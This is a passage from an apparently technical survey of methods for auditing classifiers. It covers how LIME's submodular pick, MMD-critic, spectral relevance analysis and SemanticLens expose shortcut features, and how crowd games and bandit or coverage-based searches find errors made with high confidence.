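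Every worker saw explanations when choosing between the classifiers, so this experiment can't show how much explanations add to reading the posts alone. The task was also easier than most audits. A worker who sees "Posting" and "Host" next to a list of religious words has a strong hint about which classifier is worse. An auditor with only one classifier has to judge whether its explanations are acceptable without a better classifier's explanations to compare them with.

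The last of these experiments used the pick step to repair the original classifier. Workers saw ten posts, each with a ten-word explanation, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words and retrained the classifier. Ten workers in the first round produced ten classifiers. Five new workers then reviewed each of these, which produced 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250.

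The workers were never shown or told about the web pages, yet accuracy on those pages rose over the rounds, and it rose more when submodular pick had chosen the posts. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds took just under 11 minutes. By the end, workers had removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random picks, presumably because submodular pick showed them fewer repeated words. Workers can delete useful words too, so the higher accuracy on the web pages is stronger evidence for submodular pick than the number of words removed.

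The workers largely agreed. At least half of them had selected 174 of the 200 words, and all of them had selected 68. Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifiers were converging on similar, correct models. But the workers judged words by their meaning alone, so they would also have agreed to keep a shortcut word that looked religious. If one prolific poster in the Christianity group often wrote "parish", for example, the word would probably have survived all three rounds.

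### Later comparisons with random picks

Some later work compares submodular pick with other ways of choosing cases, mostly by calculation rather than with human subjects. *Nothing Else Matters*, a 2016 follow-up by the same team, used two tabular datasets, one on adults' incomes and one on hospital readmissions. A simulated user received a few explanations of a classifier and used them to predict its labels for new cases. At the same level of precision, explanations chosen by submodular pick applied to many more of the new cases than randomly chosen ones. This held for LIME explanations and for a new kind called anchors, which are rules that almost guarantee the label regardless of the rest of the input.

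*Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations* (2018) is less favourable. It measures the spread of the chosen cases as the average distance from each case to its nearest neighbour among the others, so higher values mean more spread. The table shows the results for three ways of choosing cases, with four cases picked by the paper's own method.

| Distance between the cases' | Submodular pick | Random (10 runs) | The paper's own method |
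|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Predictions | 4.38 | 3.87 | 8.69 |
| Inputs | 3.20 | 3.75 | 3.80 |

Submodular pick gives slightly more spread than random choice when measured on explanations, and less when measured on inputs. This doesn't contradict the experiments with crowd workers, because spread is a different aim from coverage and one very odd case can raise it a lot. The result does suggest that cases with different explanations need not look different, so an auditor who wants to see a wide variety of inputs might do better with a random sample.

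Seppäläinen and colleagues made a broader comparison on 12 datasets. A LIME explanation is a formula, so it can also predict the classifier's output for other cases. Their method selects a handful of these formulas so that most cases have at least one that predicts their output well. The version they recommend balances the share of such cases against the average error. Five formulas were often about as accurate as a full set of 500, and greedy selection did better than random selection. On LIME explanations, their method reproduced the classifier's outputs at least as well as submodular pick did.

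That result is expected, since submodular pick is not designed to reproduce outputs. The comparison also does not show which cases would help a person notice a fault. A shortcut that affects one case in 1,000 adds little to the average error, so this method will tend to drop it too.

In the same work, a single linear formula predicted the classifier's outputs on new cases from adult income data better than the full set of local explanations did, although the formula was accurate enough for only about 60% of cases. When a classifier is that close to linear, an auditor can learn a good deal from the formula's weights before choosing any cases.

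### Does the importance score favour common words?

van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, argue that submodular pick starts from a poor measure of importance. The measure adds up weights over all explanations, so a word can become important just by being common. Suppose "the" has a weight of 0.01 in 900 explanations, and another word has a weight of 0.5 in ten. Their importances are $\sqrt{9} = 3$ and $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$, so the algorithm would rather cover "the".

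The measure was tested on two neural networks, one that labelled review sentences as positive or negative and one that sorted newsgroup posts into all 20 groups. Each test deleted words from a text in order of importance and recorded how far the network's confidence in its original label fell. The first deletions lowered confidence no more than deleting random words did, and longer runs of deletions lowered it only slightly more.

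Two other measures did better. The first divides a word's total weight by the number of explanations that contain it, which gives 0.01 for "the" and 0.5 for the rarer word. It worked slightly better on the review sentences. The second reduces a word's importance if its weight is spread over many classes, and it worked better on the newsgroups. "Posting" would keep nearly all its importance because almost all its weight is on the atheism class.

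Similar doubts apply to the many common tools that rank features for a whole model by averaging the sizes of their local weights. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues call this makeshift in *Summarize with Caution* (2022), because local methods were not designed for that purpose. *NormLime* (2019) proposes another way to combine LIME explanations for neural networks.

The criticism of the ranking is sound, but it matters less for an audit than it seems. An auditor often wants to see common words with no obvious meaning, such as "Re" and "Host", because they can be shortcuts. The team can also change the importance measure and keep the rest of the algorithm, since the greedy guarantee holds for any nonnegative importances. Van der Linden and colleagues did not test whether their measures help people find more faults.

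Averaging would make a strong but rare shortcut more likely to be covered, but it would also raise the importance of a word that got a high weight in one explanation by accident. In the example with five texts, averaging would not have changed the result for feature 1, because every feature would have an importance of 1 and the algorithm would still pick texts 4 and 5.

### Explanations that change between runs

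LIME makes copies of the input with random parts removed, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise because it gives little weight to copies that differ greatly from the original. But *SAM* (2020) reports that, for images, the patches LIME highlighted often changed with the random seed and the number of copies.

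Small changes in the explanations can alter which cases are picked. If LIME happened to leave feature 6 out of the explanation for text 5, that text would add only 1 to the coverage after text 4 was picked, the same as text 1. The auditor would then see one or the other depending on how the program breaks ties. Adding up weights over many cases averages out much of the noise for common words, but a rare word appears in few explanations, so its importance score is the least reliable.

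More copies make an explanation more stable, but halving the random error takes about four times as many. Researchers have developed versions of LIME that aim to be more stable, and *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys LIME's variants. A simple precaution is to repeat the whole procedure with several seeds and see which words keep appearing. The auditor can also test an explanation without relying on LIME, by deleting the suspicious word from every post that contains it and running the classifier again.

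None of this helps against deliberate deception, since a developer can build a model whose explanations hide what it relies on.

### Photographs

Submodular pick needs each column to represent the same feature in every row. The word "Posting" is the same feature in any post, but patches of snow in two photographs are different sets of pixels. Unless the patches are matched, each has its own column and an importance based on one image, so the algorithm can't detect that the classifier relies on snow across images.

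Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing patches by features such as colour histograms, but left the pick step for images to future work. In their study of wolves and huskies, they assembled the set of ten photographs themselves. The method of Seppäläinen and colleagues does not solve the problem of picking images either, at least with LIME's patches, because it must apply one case's formula to other cases, and a formula about one photograph's patches has no meaning for another photograph.

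A team could use a second model to name what each patch shows and use those names as the columns. Snow would then be a single feature with a large importance. But the picks would depend on the names, and a shortcut the second model couldn't name, such as a scanner's faint noise pattern, would still be missed.

### Explaining every case first

To fill in $W$, the algorithm needs an explanation for every case in the pool, including the thousands that nobody will read. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* calls this a major challenge. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. At three seconds each, 10,000 cases take a little over eight hours, which is acceptable for a check before deployment. For a large image network, one explanation took about ten minutes, so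 10,000 would have taken 69 days. Computers are faster now, but 10,000 cases with 5,000 copies each still require 50 million runs of the classifier. If the classifier is a large language model, those runs could cost far more than the auditor's time.

A team can explain a random sample of the pool instead. Seppäläinen and colleagues found that their method did not need an explanation for every case, and they chose 500 random explanations as the default. That would reduce 50 million runs to 2.5 million. They measured how well the chosen formulas reproduced the classifier's outputs on average, and a few unusual cases hardly affect that average. A feature that occurs in one case in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing among 500 random cases. If it doesn't appear, it has no column in $W$, and submodular pick cannot show it at any budget.

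## Typical cases, atypical cases and clusters of explanations

When submodular pick works poorly, as it does on photographs, an auditor can compare whole cases and inspect some typical and some unusual ones. The auditor can also compare whole explanations, group the similar ones, and inspect a few from each group.

A prototype is a case that is typical of the data. A criticism is a case that a given set of prototypes represents badly. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 photographs labelled "horse". Of these, 600 show a horse with a rider, 300 show a horse in a field, 99 show a foal in a stable, and one is blank because the camera failed. A photograph of a horse with a rider is a good prototype. A photograph of a foal is a criticism if none of the prototypes shows a foal, but it stops being one if somebody adds a foal to the prototypes.

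The blank photograph is an outlier, a case unlike nearly all the others. An error is any case that the classifier labels wrongly, whether or not it is an outlier. For example, a classifier might mislabel an ordinary rider and label all 99 foals correctly.

### MMD-critic

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, presented a method called MMD-critic that picks both prototypes and criticisms. It needs a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that scores how similar two cases are. A common choice is $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2)$, which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses these scores to measure how badly a set $S$ of $m$ prototypes matches a pool of $n$ cases:

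$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n} k(x_i,x_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j\in S} k(x_i,x_j)$$

The discrepancy is low when the prototypes resemble many cases in the pool but not each other. MMD-critic chooses prototypes greedily, each time adding the case that leaves the discrepancy lowest.

If two horse photographs have a similarity of 1 when they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise, MMD² is the sum of the squared differences between each kind's share of the pool and its share of the prototypes. With one prototype, MMD² is 0.26 for a rider and 0.86 for a field photograph, so the first prototype is a rider. Adding a field photograph lowers MMD² to 0.06, and adding another rider as the third prototype lowers it to 0.015. Adding a foal third would have raised it to 0.13, because foals would then make up a third of the prototypes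 but only a tenth of the pool.

To find criticisms, MMD-critic uses the witness function, which compares how much a case resembles the pool with how much it resembles the prototypes:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x,x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\in S} k(x,x_j)$$

| Kind of photograph | Share of the pool | Share of the prototypes | Witness function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | 60% | 66.7% | −0.067 |
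| Field | 30% | 33.3% | −0.033 |
| Foal | 9.9% | 0% | 0.099 |
| Blank | 0.1% | 0% | 0.001 |

The method picks cases where $f$ is far from zero in either direction, with an extra term that penalises criticisms that resemble each other. The first criticism here is a foal. The second is a rider, because the prototypes slightly over-represent riders, which also moves $f$ away from zero. The blank photograph comes last because a single unusual case in a large pool hardly affects the discrepancy.

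In a review that NIPS (2016) published with the paper, a reviewer complained that the criticism step looked like a way of selecting outliers, yet the experiments did not compare it with any existing method for doing so. The horse example shows that selecting criticisms can differ from selecting outliers, but the objection has some merit on real data, where the penalty for similar criticisms can lead the method to choose an outlier over a second foal.

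Greedy selection has the same 63% guarantee here as in submodular pick, but only under strict conditions. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides for a journal club on the paper, lists sufficient conditions. One is that no two different cases have a similarity above $1/(n^3+2n^2-2n-3)$, if a case's similarity to itself is 1. With 1,000 photographs, that limit is about one in a billion, so the kernel would have to give every pair of different photographs a similarity of almost zero. The greedy search may still work well without the guarantee, as it did with the horses.

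### Four people and some foxes

Kim and colleagues tested whether the chosen cases help people understand a collection of photographs. In each question, a participant saw six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and had to say which group a new photograph belonged to. Four men took part, and each answered 18 questions after three practice questions. The participants saw the groups in four ways, three of which used the same number of images.

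| Images shown for the groups | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random images | 55% | 1.31 |
| The full set, 100 images per species | 56% | 1.86 |

Chosen images seem to have helped more than random ones or showing everything. The evidence for adding criticisms is much weaker, because the study has only 72 scored answers, divided among four conditions. Another reviewer pointed out that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked just as well.

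The participants were also learning what the groups look like, whereas an auditor has to judge a classifier. MMD-critic uses the classifier only if its kernel does, so with an ordinary kernel it picks the same cases for every classifier. The original and cleaned newsgroup classifiers would get identical prototypes and criticisms, although only one of them relies heavily on "Posting". Checking whether the classifier labels the criticisms correctly is a reasonable test of unusual cases, but it reveals little about a shortcut that gives the correct label.

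The kernel also determines which cases count as typical. Kim and colleagues measured similarity between photographs of dogs using features from a neural network, and the criticisms included a black-and-white picture and dogs in costume. If those features had ignored colour, the black-and-white picture might not have stood out.

### Spectral relevance analysis

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) present spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). The method makes a heatmap for every case, showing which parts of the input influenced the classifier, then sorts the heatmaps into clusters and shows a person a few from each. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions, and researchers use the name for a model that gets the right answer for the wrong reason.

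The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the classifier's score and divides it up backwards through the layers until it reaches the pixels. If $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributes to unit $j$ in the next layer, unit $i$ gets the relevance

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

For example, if a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and two earlier units contributed 3 and 1 to it, those units get relevances of 0.6 and 0.2. The relevances of all the pixels add up to the score. LRP produces a heatmap with one forward and one backward run through the model, whereas LIME needs thousands of runs, but LRP requires access to the model's internals.

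SpRAy shrinks each heatmap to a small grid, 20 by 20 in the main experiments, and links it to the heatmaps most similar to it. Let $W$ be the matrix of link strengths and $D$ the diagonal matrix that holds each heatmap's total link strength. The method calculates the eigenvalues of

$$L = D - W$$

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, if four heatmaps form two pairs, with a link of strength 1 inside each pair, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros indicate two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.1, but the jump after the second eigenvalue still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues look for such a jump, called an eigengap, in the eigenvalues of a normalised version of $L$.

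### The horse photographs with a copyright tag

The researchers applied this to PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. They compared a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small patterns in different areas of an image, with a deep neural network. The table gives average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks photographs that contain the object above those that don't. A perfect score is 100.

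| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 |
| Bird | 45.90 | 80.77 |
| Average over 20 classes | 59.99 | 72.12 |

The older classifier was much worse than the neural network overall but almost as good on horses. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag near the bottom, usually on the left, and the older classifier had learned to recognise the tag. It no longer detected a horse in a horse photograph after the researchers removed the tag, and it detected a horse in a picture of a sports car on a meadow after they added one. Removing the tag barely changed the neural network's score.

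SpRAy found four clusters among the older classifier's heatmaps for horses. In one, the relevance fell on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other parts of a riding competition. In the remaining two, it fell on the tag, with one cluster for upright photographs and one for wide ones. This split suggests that the clusters depend on where the relevance falls in the image, so a tag that appeared in a different place each time might not form a cluster.

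Clustering the photographs did not separate those with the tag, and neither did clustering the neural network's heatmaps. The tag covers few pixels, so it has little effect on how similar two photographs are, but it dominated the older classifier's heatmaps. A method that selects cases from the data alone could easily have missed the tag.

The researchers, however, already knew about the tag from inspecting heatmaps by hand, so this was not a blind test. Ten random heatmaps of horse photographs would include at least one with the tag 89% of the time, so an auditor who already suspects the class doesn't need clustering to find a shortcut this common.

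The stronger evidence for SpRAy comes from the aeroplane class. To make the images square for the neural network, the researchers had padded photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. For many aeroplanes, this produced plain strips of sky, and the network learned to treat these strips as a sign of an aeroplane. Nobody had noticed this when inspecting heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, but SpRAy's clusters revealed it. Padding the aeroplane photographs with random noise instead sharply lowered the network's aeroplane score, while adding sky-blue padding to photographs without aeroplanes raised it.

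An auditor can also use the eigenvalues to decide which classes to inspect first. Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked the classes by their second eigenvalue, which is low when the heatmaps split into nearly separate groups. An auditor who can inspect 120 cases could look at five from each of four clusters in the six highest-ranked classes. Horses ranked first for the older classifier and aeroplanes third for the neural network, so the auditor would have inspected both classes.

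### Shortcuts learned without labels

Many teams now build classifiers on a foundation model, a large model that someone else has already trained on a broad collection of data. This training is often unsupervised, meaning that it uses no labels for the task. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for shortcuts in such models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), later published in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

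One COVID-19 classifier was built on PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. The data combined 2,597 X-rays from the NIH, none of them with COVID-19, and 535 from a more varied collection on GitHub. Its accuracy on the test set, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but on the GitHub images it reached only 75.2% and flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19 as having it.

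To find out why, the researchers used a version of LRP that explains why a model represents two images as similar. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, the similarity came from text printed on both images. This test needs no labels and no record of where each image came from. It can also reveal a fault in the model before anyone builds classifiers on it, all of which may inherit the fault.

General-purpose models had related problems. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, represented two garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo. A truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5% accuracy when the researchers put a logo on every image. In photographs of fish, three models responded mainly to the people and hardly to the fish. When the researchers kept only photographs with people and rebalanced the classes, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for a classifier built on one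 of these models and from 83.1% to 75.6% for a classifier built on another. These drops are modest, but each test targeted only one known shortcut.

Detectors of faulty products can have the same weakness. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reports that every detector it studied relied on irrelevant features in at least some cases, and that combining several detectors reduced the problem.

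### Searching inside the model

Some newer tools examine what a model has learned to recognise instead of grouping its explanations. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) collect the image patches that most strongly activate each neuron, about 30 per neuron in their ImageNet experiments. They run these patches through a model such as CLIP, which turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers, and average the results for each neuron. An auditor can then type a word and find the neurons whose patches match it best.

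*X-SYS* (2026) presents SemanticLens as an interactive tool and gives the example of searching for "watermark" to find neurons that respond to watermarks. A search for "pasta" in an image classifier found a neuron for carbonara and another for dough. A neuron that responds to watermarks may not affect the classifier's decisions, so SemanticLens also measures how much each neuron contributes to a given prediction and retrieves the images that activate it.

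A search works only if the auditor thinks of the right word, and few people would have searched for "padding" when checking aeroplanes. SemanticLens partly addresses this by comparing every neuron with a list of valid concepts and a list of known shortcuts. It marks neurons that match neither list as unexpected, so the auditor can inspect their patches. The result still depends on the model that interprets the patches. If that model is CLIP, which Kauffmann and colleagues found to rely heavily on text and faces, it may describe some neurons badly.

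### A tag in every photograph

Suppose all the horse photographs had the same tag in the same corner, and no other photographs did. A classifier that relied only on the tag would have perfect validation accuracy on horses.

MMD-critic would give no warning. The squared distance between two horse photographs $x$ and $y$ is the sum of one part for the tag and one for the rest:

$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = \lVert x_{\text{tag}}-y_{\text{tag}}\rVert^2 + \lVert x_{\text{rest}}-y_{\text{rest}}\rVert^2$$

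The first part is always zero, so the tag has no effect on which cases are typical among horses. Every prototype and every criticism has the tag. SpRAy fails for much the same reason. All the heatmaps highlight the same corner, so that corner cannot divide them into clusters.

But an auditor would see the tag in the heatmap of any horse photograph, since they all show it. An auditor can therefore easily find a shortcut that affects a whole class by examining the explanation for one randomly chosen image, provided they recognise it as a shortcut. An average heatmap for the class also works well, because horses appear in different places while the tag stays in one corner. Even in the actual data, where only a fifth of horse photographs have the tag, the older classifier's average heatmap for horses was bright at the bottom left.

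Boats are a harder case to audit. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the older classifier recognised boats by the water around and below them in almost every photograph. SpRAy ranked the class second for that classifier, with one or two loosely separated groups, but the classifier also relied on water in many photographs outside those groups. An auditor might also consider water a sensible cue for detecting boats. Comparing the two classifiers on the same photographs is more informative, since the neural network's heatmaps followed the boats' outlines.

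A photograph that breaks the usual connection gives clearer evidence. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested both classifiers on a photograph of a shipwreck on land. The neural network still used the wreck's outline as evidence of a boat, but the older classifier labelled the wreck an aeroplane. If every boat in the collection is on water, an auditor has to find such a photograph elsewhere. A tag is easier to test because the auditor can remove it from photographs of horses or paste it onto photographs of cars.

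Even a careful inspector can't see some shortcuts. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a detector of faulty products that compares each new photograph with photographs of good ones. Its heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, but part of its score came from very fine background detail that the resizing software had left in every image. When the researchers switched to a better resizing method, the detector's F-score fell from 0.92 to 0.80 and the share of defective products it missed rose from 4% to 26%. A team can run the same check without knowing in advance what the shortcut is, by preparing its validation images in a second, equally reasonable way and measuring accuracy again.

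## Errors the classifier makes with high confidence

Many products act on a classifier's label automatically when its confidence is high and send the case to a person when it is low. In those products, nobody reviews a mistake made with a confidence of 0.98. Researchers call a confident mistake an unknown unknown. A known unknown is a mistake made with low confidence, which gives the team some warning. Someone has to choose the confidence threshold that separates the two. Much of the research uses 0.65 for classifiers with two labels, which is low, since such a classifier's confidence in the label it chooses is normally at least 0.5.

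Auditors looking for mistakes often start with the least confident cases, which usually include many mistakes but no unknown unknowns, the mistakes a classifier makes with high confidence. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 cases with confidence near 0.6, of which the classifier gets 400 wrong, and 9,000 with confidence near 0.98, of which it gets 270 wrong. An auditor who reads the 120 least confident cases will find about 48 mistakes, all from the low-confidence group. Reading 120 random cases from the high-confidence group would turn up only about four, so to find more of them the auditor needs some clue other than confidence.

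### Paying people to beat the classifier

People can sometimes guess what a classifier will get wrong. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost described a game that paid Mechanical Turk workers to find web pages that a classifier mislabelled. They ran it on two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content, meant to keep advertisements off such pages.

Random sampling is an impractical way to find hate speech that the classifier missed, because hate speech is so rare. If one page in 1,000 contains it and the classifier is right on 95% of pages of each kind, an auditor has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that the classifier passed as harmless. Those pages would also include about 1,000 harmless ones that it flagged. Some kinds of hate speech are much rarer still, such as hatred of dwarves and of data miners, both of which Attenberg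 and colleagues report having encountered.

The game took several attempts to get right. In the first version, workers earned 1 cent for every five pages they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong, as judged by people the researchers trusted. Verdicts took between a few minutes and a few hours, so workers couldn't tell whether they were playing well. The researchers then showed them the classifier's label immediately. That led workers to submit harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which are easy to find. Some also submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong.

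The researchers responded by splitting the game into two tasks, one for offensive pages that the classifier passed and another for harmless pages that it flagged. They also tied the bonus to confidence. Players earned the full 50 cents for a page that the classifier got wrong with almost 100% confidence, and less for one that it got wrong with 75% confidence.

For comparison, student interns checked the classifier in the usual way, by inspecting an equal number of pages from each band of its scores.

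| Classifier | Share of inspected pages that were errors | Share of submitted pages that were errors |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | Over 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

The two columns count effort differently. The interns' figure includes every page they read, while the workers' figure leaves out pages they looked at but didn't submit. There were probably many of these, because workers saw the classifier's label before deciding whether to submit a page. The severity of the errors is better evidence for the game. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had labelled the page harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most of the interns' errors were near misses.

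Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the errors the workers found were isolated or followed patterns. They trained a new model on those errors to distinguish offensive pages the classifier had passed from harmless pages it had flagged. The model did fairly well on workers' errors held out of its training, which it could not have done if each error were isolated. It did badly on the interns' errors, and a model trained on the interns' errors did badly on the workers', so the two searches had apparently uncovered different weaknesses.

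Because workers searched the whole web, they could find kinds of page that the team had never collected, but their finds can't be used to estimate how often the classifier fails in use. The game also requires a task for which untrained people can find or invent new cases. It would be hard to use for chest X-rays, for example, because few people can supply them.

Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, gave workers more guidance. They approximated the classifier with simple rules and asked workers to write cases that fit a rule but whose true label differs from the one the rule assigns. If a rule labels reviews containing "great" as positive, a worker might write "a great way to waste two hours". An algorithm chose which rule to show workers next.

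### Searching groups of confident cases

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, gave people the simpler job of supplying true labels for cases that an algorithm picks from an existing pool. The algorithm uses each label to pick the next case. The auditor needs only the classifier's labels and confidence scores, and no knowledge of its training data.

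A classifier might be trained to distinguish cats from dogs using photographs in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. Colour separates the two perfectly in those photographs, so the classifier may learn nothing else. If so, it will label a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

The auditor first chooses a critical class, the label that does the most harm when it is wrong, and keeps only the cases that received this label with a confidence above the threshold. Each query, which means asking a person for the true label of a case $x$, has the utility

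$$u(x) = \mathbf{1}[\text{the label of } x \text{ is wrong}] - \gamma \cdot \text{cost}(x)$$

The cost lies between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and a cost of 1 for every photograph, finding an error earns 0.8 and checking a correct label loses 0.2. For text, the researchers made the cost grow with the number of words to read.

The algorithm then partitions the confident cases into groups with similar features and similar confidence. Each group has a short description, such as "contains 'plot' and does not contain 'boring'". A standard pattern-mining program proposes many such descriptions. The algorithm gives higher scores to short descriptions and to groups whose members are close to each other and far from other groups. It adds descriptions greedily until every case belongs to a group.

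Choosing which group to query next is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler wants to play the best machine but has to try the others to find out which one that is. The algorithm queries one random case from each group, and after that it always picks the group $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\log\sum_k n_k}{n_i}}$$

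Here $\bar{u}_i$ is the average utility of past queries in the group and $n_i$ is the number of those queries. The second term is a bonus for groups that the algorithm has rarely queried.

Each query removes a case from its group, so the share of errors among the remaining cases changes. The algorithm therefore discounts older results in both $\bar{u}_i$ and $n_i$. The weight of an old result is the number of cases left in the group now, divided by the number left when the result came in. For example, if a person has labelled 30 cases in a group of 50, 20 are left. After the tenth label, 40 were left, so the tenth result now has a weight of $20/40 = 0.5$.

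It isn't obvious why the discount should help. The cases within a group come up in random order, so the tenth result is as good a guide to the 20 remaining cases as the thirtieth. As a side effect, the discount makes the 30 results in this example count as only about 19, which raises the bonus and makes the algorithm more likely to return to the group.

The method assumes that confident errors cluster together, as the white dogs do, and that the available features can distinguish these clusters from other cases, even though the classifier failed to use those features properly. If either assumption fails, finding one error doesn't help locate the next, and the search does no better than picking cases at random.

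The researchers tested it on four datasets, with a confidence threshold of 0.65 and a budget of 20% of the confident cases:

| Dataset | Critical class | Source of the confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 snippets from film reviews | Positive | Some groups of negative snippets removed from training |
| 10,000 subjective or objective snippets about films | Objective | Some groups of snippets removed from training |
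| 50,000 Amazon reviews | Positive | Training on electronics, testing on books |
| 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs | Cat | Training only on black dogs and on cats that are not black |

To check that the errors really were concentrated in a few groups, they calculated the entropy of the errors' distribution. If $s_p$ is the share of all confident errors that fall in group $p$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_p s_p \log_2 s_p$$

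The entropy of the errors across groups is 0 if one group contains every error and 3 if eight groups share them equally. It was 32% to 37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes. Going from errors spread evenly over eight groups to errors spread evenly over four would lower it by roughly as much, so the bandit can exploit some concentration, but the errors are far from all being in one group.

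On the photographs, the search kept returning to groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and less often visited the white cats, which the classifier had seen in training. Its total utility was also higher than that of random sampling, outlier search or querying the least confident cases. The discounted bandit beat other bandit algorithms on three of the four datasets and came a close second on the Amazon reviews.

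These are favourable conditions. In three of the datasets, the researchers had created the clumps themselves by removing particular groups from the training data. The labelling budget was also large, since 20% of 5,000 confident cases would be 1,000 labels, or almost 17 hours at a minute each. An auditor with 120 labels and 60 groups would use half the labels to check just one case per group.

### Finding the same error again

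The utility that Lakkaraju and colleagues used counts the tenth white chihuahua as much as the first. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, objected that this leaves the auditor with a poor understanding of the classifier. The auditor learns less from an error that looks just like earlier ones than from a new kind of error. Finding five errors spread across a weak area, rather than in one corner of it, also shows how far the area extends. The utility also treats errors on common and rare inputs alike, although errors on common inputs matter more.

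The bandit makes this worse because once it has found a group full of errors, it keeps sampling from it. Bansal and Weld trained a classifier to tell cats from dogs, using training images with no black cats, and looked at the first five errors found by the best possible bandit policy. Most were tabby cats of the same type near a cage.

They proposed counting how much of the pool the errors cover. If $S$ is the set of errors found so far and $c_x$ is the classifier's confidence on case $x$, the utility is

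$$U = \sum_x c_x \cdot \max_{q\in S}\, \text{sim}(x,q)$$

where the similarity is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 with distance. Suppose the pool includes 100 photographs of tabbies near a cage and 100 of black cats, all labelled with a confidence of 0.9. Two photographs of the same kind have a similarity of 0.8, and two of different kinds have a similarity of 0. The first tabby error is worth $0.9 \times (1 + 99 \times 0.8) = 72.2$. A second tabby error adds only $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$, because the first already covers its neighbours. An error among the black cats would add another 72.2.

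Like the coverage in submodular pick, this utility has diminishing returns, so a greedy search is close to optimal if the locations of the errors are known. In a real search they aren't known, so the guarantee no longer holds. Bansal and Weld's greedy search scores each case by multiplying the estimated probability that it is an error by the utility it would add if it were one. The estimate starts from the classifier's confidence and changes as similar cases are labeled. If the initial estimate is 10% and has the weight of five observations, finding four errors in ten queries raises it to $(0.5 + 4)/(5 + 10) = 30\%$.

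On Bansal and Weld's versions of the same four datasets, their search scored 24% to 46% higher than the bandit on the coverage utility, and reached about 61% of the score of a greedy search that knew where every error was. The comparison with the bandit proves little, because the bandit was designed to maximise something else. Bansal and Weld also reported that their search beat querying the least confident cases on all four datasets.

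Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, got the opposite result. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 cases from each of the four test sets Bansal and Weld published, and gave each search 100 queries. On every test set, querying the least confident cases scored higher on the coverage utility than the search designed to maximise it. They do not explain why their result differs.

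A simple search can score this well because the utility depends on the confidence of the cases that an error covers, and hardly at all on the confidence of the error itself. A mistake made with a confidence of 0.66 adds almost as much to the score as one made with 0.99 if both have the same confident neighbours. Mistakes near 0.66 are much easier to find, so a search can get a high score from many of them without finding the errors that Bansal and Weld were looking for.

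### Confident errors that an auditor should expect

Maurer and Bennette had a more basic objection, which also applies to the bandit. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the labels it assigns with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. The other 10% all count as unknown unknowns if the threshold is 0.65. At a confidence just above that threshold, a calibrated classifier is wrong about 35% of the time. If a search finds errors only at these rates, it has found no more than the team could have predicted from the confidence scores.

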